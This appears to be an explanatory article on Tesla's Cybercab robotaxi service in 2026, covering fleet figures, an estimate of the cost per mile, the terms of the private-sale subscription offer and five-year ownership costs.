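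The launch added to a small service. Tesla had more than 200 taxis operating without safety drivers in six cities, according to figures from the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker that San Angelo LIVE! quoted. Waymo had more than 4,000 in 14 cities.

Tesla has since taken the Cybercab beyond Austin. By mid-November the car was operating in "some US cities", according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that paid Cybercab rides had reached Dallas and were due to start in Miami on December 10. Musk said Las Vegas and Arizona would be next. Starting in Dallas and Miami was easier because Tesla's Model Y taxis were already running there without monitors.

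At the December meeting, Tesla said its taxis had covered more than 10 million autonomous miles, up from nearly 2 million at the end of September. This rise is steep but possible. The total would have had to grow by about 20 percent a week, and double-digit weekly growth was reported in October. If about 800 cars were working on an average day, each would have driven roughly 160 miles. Tesla hasn't published the daily number of working cars, so nobody outside the company can check this.

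Musk also said he knew of "zero injuries". But the federal crash data include one driverless Tesla crash with a reported injury, although that report may be based only on a rider's claim.

Even 10 million miles brings in little money for a company of Tesla's size. If passengers had paid $1 for each mile, Tesla would have earned $10 million, compared with revenue of $28 billion in the third quarter alone.

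### What a taxi mile costs

At the Cybercab's unveiling in 2024, Musk predicted that it would eventually cost about 20 cents a mile to run and that riders would pay 30 to 40 cents. Tesla has not published the costs of its taxi service, so the estimate below relies mostly on assumptions.

It assumes that a car lasts five years and drives 50,000 miles a year, or 137 a day, with a paying passenger for 60 percent of those miles. For the rest, the car is on its way to a rider, a charger or a place to wait. The purchase price is Tesla's price to the public, since its cost of building the car is not known. The car uses 165 watt-hours per mile, a figure confirmed by Tesla's Lars Moravy. The number of remote staff follows Waymo's ratio of one person on duty for every 43 cars.

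| Cost | Basis | Cents per mile driven | Cost per paid mile if this item doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $29,990 over 250,000 miles | 12.0 | $1.07 |
| Energy | 165 Wh a mile at an assumed 15 cents per kWh | 2.5 | $0.91 |
| Tires and repairs | Assumed | 4.0 | $0.93 |
| Cleaning | Assumed $10 a day | 7.3 | $0.99 |
| Insurance | Assumed $6,000 a year | 12.0 | $1.07 |
| Remote staff | Assumed $35 an hour, day and night, shared by 43 cars | 14.3 | $1.10 |

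These items add up to 52 cents for each mile driven. Passengers pay for only 60 percent of the miles, so Tesla would need 52 ÷ 0.6, or about 87 cents, for each paid mile to cover them. This figure leaves out depots, chargers, interest, taxes and the cost of developing the software.

The cost depends most on how many paid miles each car drives in a day. If the car drives half as far each day and still lasts five years, the cost rises from 87 cents to $1.63, because the car, its insurance, its daily cleaning and the remote staff cost the same whether the car is busy or parked. If it drives the full distance but only 30 percent of its miles are paid, the cost is $1.73. Doubling any single item in the table adds at most 24 cents.

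Energy has the least effect on the cost of a paid mile. The Cybercab's record efficiency is an engineering achievement, but doubling the price of electricity would add only about 4 cents per paid mile.

Musk's figure of 20 cents per mile looks very hard to reach if it includes the price of the car. The car, energy, tires and repairs come to 18.5 cents per mile driven, leaving 1.5 cents for cleaning, insurance and staff. Tesla could get closer by building the car for much less than $29,990, or by making it last longer than 250,000 miles.

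But a driverless taxi can cost more than 20 cents a mile and still be cheaper than one with a driver. A driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 15 mph in city traffic costs $1.33 per mile driven, or $2.22 per paid mile. That is more than twice the estimated cost of everything else. A safety monitor at the same wage would cost the same, so removing the monitor saves far more than any change to the car could.

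### Staffing, idle time and two seats

Remote staff could use up much of that saving. If Tesla needed one person on duty for every 10 cars instead of every 43, the cost of a paid mile would rise to $1.65. With one for every 100, it would fall to about 73 cents. Tesla has not disclosed its ratio of remote staff to cars.

Cleaning may also cost more than the table assumes. According to Pappas (2026), *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*, Musk complained on December 3 that passengers do "unspeakable things" in the cars. A human taxi driver notices a mess immediately and may deter people from making one. In a Cybercab, Tesla has to detect the mess with a camera or wait for the next rider to complain, then send the car to a depot. The trip adds empty miles, and the car earns nothing while at the depot.

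Taxis also sit idle because demand is uneven. A fleet large enough for Friday evening has too many cars on Tuesday morning. Poor visibility has added to the idle time of Tesla's Robotaxis. Musk said that gray kittens were grounding them at night, according to a headline on Motor1. A taxi that can't work after dark misses many trips to and from bars, restaurants and airports.

Demand is also uncertain. In a Pew Research Center survey in February, seven in ten American adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car, and only 23 percent were at least somewhat comfortable. That needn't limit Tesla for now, because nearly a quarter of the adults in a large city is more than enough to keep 1,000 taxis busy. But it may not be enough for the millions of cars a year that Musk wants to make. In October 2025, he predicted that demand for the Cybercab would be "pretty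 nutty" and that Tesla wouldn't have to sacrifice its profit margins.

The Cybercab has two seats, so it cannot carry a family or group of three or more. Tesla correctly notes that most car trips carry only one or two people, and argues that extra seats add weight and cost to every trip. Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles carry up to four riders.

The smaller car saves a modest amount per mile. A Model Y costs about $8,000 more than a Cybercab and uses perhaps 280 watt-hours a mile. With the other assumptions unchanged, a paid mile would cost 95 cents in a Model Y and 87 cents in a Cybercab. That saving would disappear if the two-seater lost more than about one in twelve of its paid miles because groups couldn't fit. Tesla can avoid most of that loss by sending a Model Y to larger groups, as long as it keeps enough Model Ys. In April, Tesla expected the Cybercab to begin replacing its Model Y taxis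 and eventually to become the most common car in the fleet.

苏 concluded that whether the service can produce a steady income depends on the size of the fleet, how busy the cars are, running costs and regulation. The estimate supports the emphasis on how busy the cars are. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing its paid and empty miles per car, but it has published neither.

### The November offer

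On November 13, 2026, Tesla invited selected customers to order a Cybercab. The main terms, according to Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, were:

- a price of $29,990, including the first month of the subscription;
- an "Autonomy Subscription" of $299 a month after that;
- a non-refundable deposit of $1,000;
- delivery in Austin, possibly as early as December.

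Cabral (2026) pointed out in *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab* that the price makes the Cybercab Tesla's cheapest car. But the Cybercab won't operate without its subscription, whereas an owner of any other Tesla can cancel Full Self-Driving and still drive the car.

The offer also restricts owners to private use, so they can't charge passengers, and the car drives only within certain areas, Landymore reported. Insurance is not included. An owner who moves out of the area, or whose area Tesla stops serving, would have a car that can't take them anywhere. The federal audit poses a similar risk because it could end in a recall.

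The ban on taxi work prevents owners from earning money with the car when they don't need it, one of the main attractions Musk has long promised. When an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab raised the subject at the December meeting, Musk replied that "the taxi life is a hard life". He described a future network, similar to Uber and Airbnb, where owners could add or remove their cars, but gave no start date.

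### Five years of ownership

A buyer who keeps the car for five years pays the price and 59 further monthly fees:

$29,990 + (59 × $299) = $47,631

The subscription makes up $17,641 of this, or 37 percent. The total assumes that the deposit counts toward the price and that Tesla doesn't change the fee. Musk thinks the fee is too high, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Cutting the fee by $100 a month from the second month would save the buyer $5,900 over the five years.

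Someone who rides 12,000 miles a year would pay about 79 cents a mile, before insurance, electricity, tires and sales tax. They could get some of the money back by selling the car, but nobody yet knows what a used Cybercab is worth. Its value will depend heavily on whether Tesla still supports the car and serves the buyer's area.

At a fare of $1 a mile, the same $47,631 would pay for about 9,500 miles of taxi rides a year. People who travel less than that would probably be better off hailing a Cybercab than owning one, if Tesla can offer rides at that price. Owning one makes more sense for someone who travels a lot within the service area, or who wants a car always available with their own things in it. Ownership could be especially valuable to a person who can't drive because of a disability.

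Musk also sees the Cybercab mainly as a taxi. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that Musk described it on the October earnings call as "transport as a service", in contrast to Tesla's other models, which people would want to own. Moravy told investors on the same call that every Cybercab Tesla was then building went into its own fleet. Tesla described its first private deliveries as a small trial to learn how ownership would work.

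### Deliveries and a bet

On December 3, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and expand sales in 2027, although the software for rescuing an owner's stuck car was still unfinished. Levin wrote that these would be the first self-driving vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals sold to the public.

Part of the hurry comes from a bet. Landymore recounted that in 2024 the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee promised to shave his head if any customer could buy a Cybercab for $30,000 or less by the end of 2026. Musk referred to the bet at the meeting and added, "I do hate losing bets". The price of $29,990 is $10 below Brownlee's limit, excluding the compulsory subscription. Brownlee, who has ordered a Cybercab, objected that an offer open only to invited buyers isn't the public sale Musk had promised.

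A few deliveries in December would therefore show little about demand or how ready the car is for private owners. Sales to anyone who wants one, in several cities and with working rescue software, would be better evidence. Tesla has set no firm date for such sales.
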